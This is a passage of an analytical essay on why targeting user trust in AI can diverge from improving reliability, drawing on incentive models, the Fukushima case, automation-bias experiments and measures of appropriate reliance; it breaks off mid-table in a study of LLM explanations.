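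In the model, the employer cannot see how the employee divides her effort and sees only an indicator of results, x. The employer pays a wage of αx + β, where β is a fixed sum and α is the bonus for each point on the indicator. The employee weighs this pay against the burden of working and the risk of an unlucky result. In the simplest version, an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another, so she moves her hours to whichever task pays more for the next hour. She divides her time between two tasks only if the next hour on either would earn her the same.

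If an employer cannot measure one of an employee's two tasks at all, he cannot pay a bonus for it. To keep her from abandoning that task, he must also pay no bonus for the other, even if he can measure it perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality.

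The proof assumes that the builder will do some good work without a bonus. Many engineers probably would, because they dislike shipping a product that gives wrong answers and will spend time correcting it if nobody pays them to do something else. If a company pays such people a flat salary and then introduces a trust bonus, its assistant could become less reliable.

The conclusion changes if work on one task makes the other easier. If teaching basic skills makes it easier for a teacher to teach her class to think, a bonus for test scores does less damage and may help. The same might be true of some work that raises trust in AI. For example, a team has to build tests to publish accuracy figures, and the tests may reveal faults that would otherwise be hard to find.

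Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving one employee the tasks that are easy to measure and another employee the rest. An AI company could judge its marketing staff by trust and pay its engineers a fixed salary. This would protect the engineers' time but not their budget, because executives aiming at trust could still move money from engineering to marketing.

### A worked example

The builder's punctuality bonus does not depend at all on his courtesy. A trust survey does reward reliability to some extent, because users notice some improvements in it. An example with invented numbers shows that this may not be enough to keep effort from shifting to appearance.

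A team has 10 units of effort to split between reliability (r) and presentation (s). Each unit spent on reliability makes the assistant right 2 percentage points more often:

Actual reliability = 60 + 2r

Users receive little feedback about which answers were wrong. They notice less than a third of any improvement, and presentation affects them strongly:

Perceived reliability without feedback = 60 + 0.6r + 3s

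Now suppose that users do get good feedback, perhaps because the assistant forecasts something they can observe the next day. They notice the whole of any improvement, and presentation affects them less:

Perceived reliability with good feedback = 60 + 2r + s

| How the team spends its effort | Actual reliability | Perceived, without feedback | Perceived, with good feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on presentation | 60% | 90% | 70% |
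| Half on each | 70% | 78% | 75% |
| All on reliability | 80% | 66% | 80% |

Without feedback, a team that wants as much trust as possible puts all its effort into presentation. Users then think the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, when the actual figure is 60 per cent. With good feedback, the same team, with the same target, puts that effort into reliability, and actual and perceived reliability both reach 80 per cent.

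A team that targets trust generally puts its effort where one more unit of work most improves users' perception. Without feedback, a unit of presentation work adds 3 points to perception and a unit of reliability work adds 0.6. With good feedback, they add 1 and 2. The team's choice doesn't depend on how much the work improves actual reliability. If each unit of reliability work improved the assistant by 4 points instead of 2, ten units would make it perfect, but if users still noticed only 0.6 of a point per unit, the team would leave it at 60 per cent.

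Even without feedback, reliability work raises trust a little. The company could truthfully announce that its users trust it more when its product improves, and a survey might confirm this. But the team neglects reliability because the same effort raises trust five times as much when it goes into improving appearances.

Competition could produce the same result in a company without a trust survey. Suppose one firm spends everything on reliability and its rival spends everything on presentation. Without feedback, customers think the first firm's assistant is right 66 per cent of the time and the rival's 90 per cent, so they buy the rival's less reliable assistant.

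Small improvements in feedback may also leave the assistant no more reliable. If feedback improves gradually, with both effects on perception moving in step from the first set of figures to the second, the team changes nothing until feedback is about 71 per cent of the way there, then switches entirely to reliability. Just before the switch, perceived reliability has fallen from 90 to about 76 per cent, so users are less badly misled, but the assistant is still right only 60 per cent of the time. Real teams would switch less abruptly, because the first hour spent on a layout usually achieves more than the hundredth. They would divide their effort so that the last unit of each kind of work changed perception by the same amount.

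Whether real products resemble the case without feedback depends on how people form their opinions. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, conclude from earlier research that an AI system's own characteristics play only a minor role in whether people trust it. Other influences include regulation, people's familiarity with AI and its effect on jobs. This suggests that making a system more reliable would do little to increase trust, although people who use a product every day may respond more strongly to its performance, which experiments on feedback can test. The comparison between reliability and appearance also arises in training, when developers reward a model for answers people approve of.

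### Signals that unreliable developers cannot afford

A reliable developer whose users cannot check its answers may still be able to prove its quality in another way. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied a similar problem in hiring. Employers cannot see how productive applicants are, but they can see their education. Spence called education a signal, meaning a visible characteristic that people can change by spending money or effort. He showed that education can reveal who is productive even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that productive applicants need less money or effort to acquire it.

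In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Getting an amount of education y takes effort, time and money worth y to a less productive worker, but only y/2 to a more productive one. The employer decides to pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. Suppose that level is 1.5. A less productive worker who studied would earn 2 but give up 1.5, leaving 0.5, so she prefers the wage of 1. A more productive worker gives up only 0.75 and keeps 1.25, so she studies. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is therefore correct, and it would be correct for any level between 1 and 2.

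If education were equally hard for both groups to obtain, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Much of the presentation in the worked example has this defect, because an unreliable developer can produce a clean layout or a page of principles as easily as a reliable one.

A guarantee is different because it costs a less reliable developer more. Suppose a developer promises users $1 for every wrong answer. Over 1,000 answers, this costs a developer whose product is 80 per cent reliable $200 and one whose product is 60 per cent reliable $400. If a reputation for reliability brings in an extra $300, the first developer gains $100 by offering the guarantee and the second loses $100. Only the first will offer it, so users can infer which product is more reliable without testing either. O'Neill's sock shop, which takes back its socks without asking questions,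 works on the same principle.

The guarantee also rewards improvement, because the developer saves money with every mistake it removes. Spence's workers couldn't improve, since their productivity was fixed. But users can claim only for wrong answers they discover. If they never discover any, the promise costs a bad developer no more than a good one. Many AI users are less able to discover mistakes than Spence's employer, who sees his employees' work after hiring them and will eventually find out if education stops predicting productivity. A user who acts on a wrong answer about tax law may not discover the mistake for years, if at all.

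Even an honest signal can be wasteful. If half of the workers in Spence's model are more productive than the other half and the employer cannot tell them apart, he pays everyone 1.5. Once education separates them, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones are left with 1.25 after the cost of their education, so both groups are worse off. An AI developer could likewise spend heavily on a certificate that truthfully sets it apart from its competitors, and have less left to improve its product.

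### Users who withhold their trust

The worked example had only two parties, and neither could punish a developer for an unreliable product. A regulator could, in principle. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) modelled users, developers and regulators together, and found conditions under which users' trust disciplines developers. They used evolutionary game theory, in which people copy the choices of others who are doing better, so successful choices spread.

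In the model, users either trust an AI system and adopt it, or do neither. Developers either build a safe system or save money by building an unsafe one. Regulators either enforce the rules or save money by not enforcing them. In the numerical runs, a safe system is worth 4 to its user, and each adoption earns the developer 4. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and the fine for an unsafe system is 1.5. The regulator receives 4 in funding whenever users adopt AI, and enforcement costs it 0.5 in the cheap case.

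In the basic version of the model, regulators end up never enforcing the rules. They get their funding whether or not they do any work, so they save the 0.5 that enforcement would cost. Developers therefore have no reason to pay for safety, and heavier fines make no difference because nobody imposes them. Users refuse unsafe AI if it harms them on balance. If it still benefits them, they all trust and adopt it, even though no developer has made it safe.

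Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps only partly. In some runs it produced a cycle. Once enforcement made developers comply, regulators had nobody to catch and earned no reward, so they stopped enforcing. Unsafe products then returned and enforcement began again, while users kept trusting throughout.

The most successful version adds discerning users, who adopt AI only if the regulator has a good reputation. A lax regulator loses its funding and earns nothing, while a diligent one keeps 3.5 after paying for enforcement. Under a diligent regulator, a developer earns 3.5 from a safe product and 2.5 from an unsafe one, so it chooses safety. Trust, enforcement and safe development then support one another.

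This depends on enforcement being cheap enough. When Alalawi and colleagues raised its cost to 5, more than the regulator's entire funding, discerning users could no longer secure safe AI. Where unsafe AI would still have been of some use, their caution also made them miss out on it. The model's main assumptions are as follows:

- Everyone knows each regulator's reputation beforehand, and the reputation is accurate.
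- Users judge the regulator and never examine the AI system.
- Regulators lose their funding when users stay away.
- A regulator that enforces the rules catches every unsafe developer it deals with, and the fine exceeds the cost of safety.
- Users cannot choose between rival products, and developers cannot move to a country with weaker rules.
- Companies are not racing one another to release more capable systems.

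The model's predictions depend mostly on its assumption about reputation, which is like removing the option of spending on presentation from the worked example, at least for regulators. A real regulator might find that press releases improve its reputation more cheaply than inspections do, and users who relied on that reputation would be no better protected than users who relied on a polished interface. Alalawi and colleagues say that researchers still need to test the model's predictions against real behaviour.

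A successor model in *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) drops the separate regulator and lets users check developers themselves. It defines trust as checking less often. Some users check every time until they have seen three safe results in a row, then check only a quarter of the time. In one set of simulations, the penalty for unsafe products was only a fifth of the cost of safety, but developers still converged on safe products when checking cost little. When each check cost an eighth of the benefit of safe AI, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it cost a quarter of that benefit, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

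Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI is stable only if penalties exceed the cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally. Their model supports making systems easy to check, which is a more specific aim than making people trust them.

### Fear of public alarm before Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later said the immediate cause was a total loss of power, including batteries, and acknowledged that the underlying cause was inadequate preparation for severe accidents. TEPCO said it was underprepared partly because it had worried about how safety work would look.

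In 2002 TEPCO completed a set of measures against severe accidents at its nuclear plants, including a way to vent the reactor containment and power connections between units, and then added no more. In a plan for reforming its nuclear division, TEPCO (2012) wrote of concern that new measures could lead people living nearby to think the existing plants were unsafe. It also mentioned a fear of strengthening the anti-nuclear movement. With hindsight, TEPCO judged that it could have diversified its safety systems by following measures that other countries had taken.

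TEPCO's case shows the conflict between trust and safety more clearly than the worked example, in which reliability work raised trust slightly but was passed over for something that raised it more. TEPCO staff feared that visible safety work would lower trust, because people would take a new safeguard as a sign that the plant needed one. Such an organisation has a reason to neglect safety even if it spends nothing on publicity. The plan contains no evidence that TEPCO moved money from safety to public relations.

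The plan also does not show that fear of alarming people caused the accident. It lists several other reasons for the lack of safety measures. Managers were complacent about severe accidents, the company worried about lawsuits and forced shutdowns, and staff were busy with paperwork. The people who assessed tsunami risk also misjudged it, thinking their figure of 5.7 metres was cautious because the highest wave on record was 3.1 metres. TEPCO did not say how much each factor mattered, and it described its analysis as unfinished.

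The plan is also TEPCO's account of its own failure. When the plan appeared, DW's *Fukushima report faults TEPCO* (2012) noted that critics had accused TEPCO of trying to dodge responsibility, and a company facing that accusation may like to mention the public's anxieties. The official inquiry for the National Diet of Japan, the country's parliament, instead emphasized habits such as obedience and a reluctance to question authority. Still, TEPCO had little to gain by admitting that it had held back safety measures partly for the sake of appearances.

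One of TEPCO's proposed remedies was to publish a map of the risks that could lead to reactor core damage and keep it up to date. This could remove the reason for holding back new safeguards. If people living near a plant already know about a danger, a new safeguard shows them only that the company has reduced it.

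## How closely does people's trust follow a system's reliability?

In the worked example, the team's choice between reliability and appearance depended on how much of an improvement users noticed. Psychologists have studied similar questions for decades, first with pilots and plant operators who supervised automatic equipment, and more recently with people who take advice from chatbots.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

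Lee and See describe well-placed trust by three properties: calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between trust and what a system can do.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. Suppose several navigation apps range from 50 to 95 per cent in how often they find the fastest route, but users' trust ratings for them range only from 70 to 75 out of 100. Even if the ratings rise with quality, they differ too little to be much help in choosing an app. Jacovi and colleagues suggest an experiment in which researchers change a system and see whether trust changes too, which is largely a test of resolution.

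Specificity is how closely trust follows the reliability of particular parts of a system, or its reliability at particular moments. For example, a translation program might be right 95 per cent of the time in French and 65 per cent in Finnish. A user who translates equally from both and expects it to be right 80 per cent of the time is well calibrated on average, but she trusts it too little in French and too much in Finnish. Trust can also be specific in time. A driver whose car steers by camera should trust it less once heavy rain starts, whatever its record over the past year.

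A survey of how much people trust a product overall can show at most whether their trust matches the product's reliability on average, not whether they know when to stop trusting it.

### Misuse and disuse

The terms misuse and disuse, for relying on automation too much or too little, come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse can lead people to monitor automation badly or make biased decisions. False alarms commonly cause disuse, and they often happen because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is.

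When faults are rare, most of the warnings from even an accurate alarm can be false. Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 1,000 hours of operation, and an alarm detects 99 per cent of faults and goes off in 1 per cent of the hours without a fault. Over 100,000 hours it will go off correctly 99 times and falsely 999 times, so about 91 per cent of its alarms are false. An operator who learns to ignore it has judged it fairly accurately, but she will miss the real faults too. A better alarm would help her much more than urging her to trust this one.

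Parasuraman and Riley also describe automation "abuse", in which designers and managers automate tasks without properly considering how people will then perform, leaving the operator to do whatever the machine does not. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so the designer may be partly at fault when an operator relies on automation too much or too little.

Whether people use a system also depends on their confidence in themselves. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, cite a finding that operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than their own ability. An operator who correctly judges that a machine is right 85 per cent of the time can therefore still be wrong to reject it, because she overestimates herself. If she is right 75 per cent of the time but believes she is right 90 per cent of the time, she will do the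 job herself and make more mistakes than the machine would.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss problems it does not flag (an error of omission). *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that produced many errors of both kinds.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

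| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, out of the 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | None given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

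The students did better overall with the aid, giving about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events it got wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a press account of what appears to be the same experiment, treated the results as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. Whether such an aid makes flying safer depends on how much harm each mistake does. If mistakes on the 12 events were twice as harmful as the others, the students would have been safer without the aid.

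The students who used the aid underrated it, so an inflated opinion of it cannot explain their errors. It announced 94 per cent of events, but they estimated on average that it announced only about 81 per cent, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions. A warning that lowered their opinion further would have made their beliefs less accurate, and might not have made them look at the gauges.

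### Attention and rare failures

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) link automation bias to complacency, which means monitoring automation less closely than one should, and attribute both to how people direct their attention. They find that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

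Skitka's experiment fits this account in most respects. The joystick demanded constant attention, and the aid gave students a reason to look at the gauges less often. But students with the aid did not track the target significantly better than students without it, and they found the session just as difficult. It is unclear how they used any attention they saved by neglecting the gauges.

If people look most carefully where they expect trouble, making an aid more reliable can make its remaining failures less likely to be caught. Suppose that checking a case takes a user one unit of effort and always reveals a failure if there is one, and that an uncaught failure is as bad for her as spending 20 units of effort. Checking is then worthwhile only if the aid fails in more than 5 per cent of cases. If it fails in 6 per cent, a sensible user will check every case and catch every failure. If a better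 aid fails in 3 per cent, she will stop checking, and three failures in every 100 cases will get through instead of none.

She is still better off, since she now loses 60 units over 100 cases instead of 100. The result is worse if the failures harm somebody else, such as a patient or a passenger, because she saves the effort while the other person bears the loss. She also gets less practice at recognising failures as they become rarer.

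Professional experience only partly protects people from trusting a system too much. Radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when a decision aid gave them wrong recommendations, though the less experienced were more likely to follow them. Experienced pilots have sometimes been more prone to errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the automation did not flag it.

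Suspicious people may not be better at judging how reliable a system is. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while people who scored low detected 18.7 per cent. They suggest, as an idea for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

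### Advisors that are always wrong

Skitka's students could check the aid against gauges that were always right, but someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject often has nothing to check its answer against. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people in this position learn how reliable their advisor is.

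Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, logic and probability, and got about half of them right. One was whether a billiard ball or an exact model of the Earth at the same size would be smoother. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant adopted its view. They had warned everyone that the advisor might not always be correct.

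The table gives the percentage of participants who came round to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Advisor had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3 | Yes | 67 | Not tested | 21 |
| 3 | No | 38 | Not tested | 48 |
| 4, language model | Yes | 90 | 55 | Not tested |
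| 4, human advisor | Yes | 51 | 45 | Not tested |

The first two experiments used 123 and 128 students. With feedback, participants relied less on a model with a bad record, but 61 per cent still accepted its fifth answer after seeing it get four wrong. However, they had been unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. Without feedback, the model's record made no difference. The worked example assumed that users without feedback notice less than a third of an improvement in reliability, but in the second experiment, the final decisions of participants without feedback reflected practically none of the difference between a model that had always been right and one that had never been.

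The third experiment randomly assigned whether each of 420 students received feedback. It also made persuasion harder by using as the fifth question the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, so the model always argued for a wrong answer. With feedback, the previously helpful model persuaded 67 per cent of participants and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded 48 per cent and the helpful one 38 per cent. This 10-point gap could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that a bad record makes a model more persuasive.

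The participants who followed the helpful model trusted it with good reason, because they had seen it answer correctly four times out of four. That trust led two-thirds of them to give up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Good feedback taught them how reliable the model had been, but it did not help them recognise its next mistake.

In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, the first four conversations were about questions on which participants felt confident. When the model disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 83 per cent of the time if it always argued for the truth and 53 per cent of the time if it never did. They therefore resisted many of the false answers, yet by the fifth conversation they relied on both models equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude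 that the model was unreliable.

The third experiment also tested hints that named an answer in a single line, without any argument. Hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did, but when participants received feedback, a good record made hints more persuasive too. 25 per cent of participants followed a hint when earlier hints had always been right, compared with 6 per cent when they had never been right. Participants may simply have learned whether the advice was a useful clue, without forming anything like a relationship with the model.

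The fourth experiment used American adults recruited online instead of students, and compared a language model with human advisors who had the same instructions. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83 per cent of the time and with the human advisors 65 per cent of the time. Even in first conversations, when the participant and advisor disagreed, the model persuaded 83 per cent of participants, compared with 50 per cent for human advisors. Trust in the model started high and mostly fell when participants learned of its errors.

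Human advisors gained little from a good record, perhaps because they could not explain the right answers they had to defend. In 35 per cent of the conversations where they argued for a true answer, they supported it with false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. The model did so in about 5 per cent.

These experiments probably exaggerate some effects. Participants earned nothing extra for being right and had only five short conversations in one sitting. The models were instructed to lie, whereas ordinary chatbots are usually meant to answer correctly. Participants also got either immediate, authoritative feedback or none, while real users get something in between, such as a recipe that fails or an accountant who disagrees.

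The experiments also made learning easier than it usually is by comparing a system that was always right with one that was never right. A more realistic improvement in accuracy is from 85 to 95 per cent, which a user who receives perfect feedback on four answers can easily miss. She will see no mistakes 52 per cent of the time with the worse product and 81 per cent of the time with the better one. Users may therefore need feedback on dozens of answers before their trust reflects a difference of this size.

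### Measuring trust

How closely trust appears to follow reliability also depends on what researchers measure. Most use questionnaires. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, examined the most common one, which dates from 2000 and was written for automation in general. Seven of its statements express trust and five express distrust. Researchers often reverse the distrust scores and average all 12.

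In an online experiment, 1,485 people watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated them with this questionnaire. Scharowski and colleagues found that a single scale from distrust to trust fitted the answers poorly, and that the fit was acceptable only when they treated trust and distrust as separate. A single average can therefore give similar scores to people with different attitudes. For example, a radiologist who agrees strongly with every statement, because she values a program but watches it closely, gets nearly the same middling score as a colleague with no opinion of it.

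Even a good questionnaire measures only attitudes, which can differ from behaviour. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants rated how likely they would be to follow a model's advice in a real situation. They gave the model that was never right 2.5 out of 7, but 61 per cent had just followed its advice.

Many researchers therefore observe behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

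In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that do take this into account, and ten of the 22 experiments use one or both. The first is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start with a wrong answer and the AI gives the right one. The second is how often people keep their answer when it is right and the AI gives a wrong one.

A hypothetical example shows what information the two rates add. Suppose an aid is right in 70 of 100 cases and its users, working alone, are right in 50. Initially, both are right in 30 cases, only the aid is right in 40, only the user is right in 20, and both are wrong in 10. Assume also that users keep their answer whenever the aid agrees with it.

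| User | Agrees with the aid | Switches to right advice | Resists wrong advice | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all advice | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70 |
| Switches in 60% of disagreements, at random | 76% | 60% | 40% | 62 |
| Can often tell good advice from bad | 76% | 80% | 80% | 78 |

The last two users agree with the aid equally often, and each changes their mind in 36 cases. Measures of agreement and switching therefore don't distinguish them, even though one gets 16 more cases right. Schemmer's rates do. If a person follows a fixed share of advice whether or not it is correct, her two rates add up to 100 per cent. A higher total is a sign of discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect.

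In the fifth conversations of Jones and colleagues' last experiment, the advisor always disagreed with the participant, so the results show both how often people accepted good advice and how often they rejected bad advice. The language model persuaded 78 per cent of the participants who had started with the wrong answer, and 37 per cent of those who had started with the right answer resisted it, for a total of 115. With human advisors, the rates were 65 and 67 per cent, for a total of 132. Participants relied more on the model but seem to have been worse at telling its good advice from its bad, although this second difference could be due to chance.

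Schemmer's rates still leave out cases where the person and the AI start with the same answer. In the example, these include the 10 cases where both are wrong and nothing prompts the user to think again. The rates also leave out errors of omission like those in Skitka's experiment, because when an aid gives no advice, the user has nothing to accept or reject.

Researchers also cannot calculate the rates unless people answer before they see the advice. People did so in 20 of the 22 experiments, but a doctor who opens a scan already marked by the AI has no first answer of her own. Novices were the participants in 20 of the experiments, so the results may not apply to professionals.

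### Decisions without a right answer

Calculating these rates requires knowing which answers were right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that for many real decisions nobody knows the right answer. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head.

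The tool correctly told her which path was shorter, and she was right to believe it. Her trust was well calibrated by the usual measures, but it is hard to say that she decided well. She might have done better to wait for the fog to lift, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker. Nothing in the exchange raised the question of whether to go on at all.

Benk and Sokol use a distinction from decision theory. In a "small-world" problem, such as a card game, the possible situations and their consequences are known, even if some of the odds still have to be learned. In a "large-world" problem, some of the possibilities can't be known in advance. They argue that researchers developed the idea of calibrated trust for industrial controls, which are mostly small worlds, and then extended it to medicine, law and personal advice without checking that its assumptions still held.

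Calibrating trust to reliability assumes that somebody can tell whether the AI's output was correct. It also assumes that the standard of correctness is stable, but a conversation with an AI may change what the user wants. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot for the cheapest flat in town and come away wanting a quiet one. Finally, it assumes that the goals and options are settled and the user only has to decide whether to accept the advice.

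One reply is that researchers need to define the decision more carefully. Benk and Sokol discuss two works that take this approach. In 2024 Guo and colleagues proposed measuring reliance against a benchmark from statistical decision theory, which assumes that the value of each outcome is known and that an ideal user updates her beliefs rationally. In 2025 Hullman and colleagues found that experiments on AI advice often leave the decision underspecified. They argued that studies without a decision-theoretic framework cannot support rigorous claims about what people should have done, and should count mainly as descriptions of what people did.

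A benchmark of this kind can correct unfair judgements. In the example above, a user who cannot tell good advice from bad does best by following all of it, which gets 70 cases right. The user who switched at random got 62, so she lost 8 by following the aid too rarely, even though she accepted 12 wrong recommendations. A researcher who looked only at those 12 would conclude that she relied on the aid too much and might advise her to trust it less, which would make her results worse.

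Benk and Sokol reply that the method works only once someone has defined the problem, which they consider the difficult part. They also object that Hullman and colleagues' standard excludes the situations of most interest. Their objection does not undermine the experiments described here, because a gauge is either in the red zone or not and Jones and colleagues' questions all had correct answers, but it does limit how far the results extend. For example, someone who leaves her job on a chatbot's advice may never learn what would have happened if she had stayed, so neither she nor a researcher can say whether she trusted the chatbot too much.

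For such decisions, Benk and Sokol want people and AI tools to work out the goals, options and uncertainties together, and they would judge the process more than the outcome. They concede that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success because she had reached it sensibly. Developers would also need some way to show that their tool improves the process. If they could only ask users whether they felt well advised, they would again be surveying trust.

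## Which design changes raise trust without helping people spot errors?

Redesigning an AI tool can change how readily users accept its answers, how well they tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or both. If users become more willing to accept its answers, a trust survey will probably show it, even if they have become no better at spotting errors.

### Readiness to accept and discrimination

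Psychologists separate these two effects with signal detection theory, which is used to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Under this theory, each answer from an AI tool gives the user some impression of how sound it is, and she accepts the answer if the impression is good enough. Right answers tend to make a better impression than wrong ones, but some wrong answers seem sounder than some right ones. If she lowers her standard, she accepts more answers of both kinds. This doesn't change her discrimination, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which depends on how far apart her impressions of the two are.

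The usual measure of discrimination is d-prime:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A user who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d-prime of 0, while one who accepts 84 per cent of right answers and 16 per cent of wrong ones has a d-prime of about 2.

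Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its developer is considering two redesigns, one that makes the tool look more reassuring and one that makes its answers easier to check. A user gains 1 unit when she accepts a right answer and loses 5 when she accepts a wrong one.

| | Original | Reassuring redesign | Easier to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 76 | 64 |
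| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| All answers accepted | 68 | 91 | 68 |
| d-prime | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.68 |
| Net benefit | 20 | 1 | 44 |

After the reassuring redesign, users accept a third more answers, which the developer could truthfully report as a rise in reliance. But their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones barely changes, and the net benefit falls from 20 to 1. The redesign that makes answers easier to check more than doubles the net benefit, but the number of accepted answers stays the same, so a developer who tracked only that number would miss the improvement.

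The reassuring redesign can still benefit users overall. They accept 16 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones, so they gain as long as accepting a wrong answer does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. That might be true of a tool that recommends films, but probably not of one that recommends drug doses.

Changing how readily users accept answers has a limited benefit. With a d-prime of 0.93, even the best possible standard for accepting answers would give a net benefit of about 23. To do much better, users need a more accurate tool or a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, draw a similar distinction between relying on AI at the wrong overall rate and failing to recognise when following it would help.

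The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers has to shrink as both rates approach 100 per cent. Its fall from 35 percentage points to 20 therefore doesn't by itself show that the reassuring redesign made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. D-prime allows for this shrinkage, but it relies on the assumption that people's impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, so small differences in d-prime mean little.

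Displaying an AI answer can lead people to answer questions they would otherwise decline. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to respond. The AI's advice was wrong by design. When AI was available, participants almost never declined, and they were correct about a third as often as people without AI but nearly twice as confident. It made no difference whether they asked for the advice or the screen simply displayed it. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors made them more careful, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. Because the advice was never right, these experiments cannot measure how well people tell right advice from wrong.

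### Explanations

Researchers in explainable AI often aim to raise trust. Visser and colleagues point out that an explanation can also expose a fault in an output, a use they say researchers have tended to neglect. Their example is LIME, a popular method for explaining a model's predictions. The paper that introduced it included a case in which an explanation revealed that a system had relied on a false causal connection, but its general discussion of the benefits was about "getting humans to trust" machine learning.

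In 2021 Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations improve the decisions that people and AI make together. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that people performed no better with explanations than when they saw only the AI's confidence.

Language models can explain themselves much more fluently than those earlier systems. In May 2026 Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of explanation on 125 high-school graduates. The participants judged whether a model had correctly answered problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were meant to be too hard for them to solve but not too hard to discuss. Each participant saw eight problems, four of which the model had got wrong, and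 earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **Answer only:** the model's answer without any explanation.
- **Reasoning trace:** the answer and the full text that the model generated while working on the problem.
- **Trace summary:** the answer and a shortened version of that text, similar to what the largest AI companies show their users.
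- **One-sided explanation:** the answer and an argument that it was right, which another model wrote afterwards.
- **Two-sided explanation:** the answer and arguments both for and against it.

In the table, false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The d-prime figures follow from the acceptance rates.

| Condition | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust | d-prime |
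|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Trace summary | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
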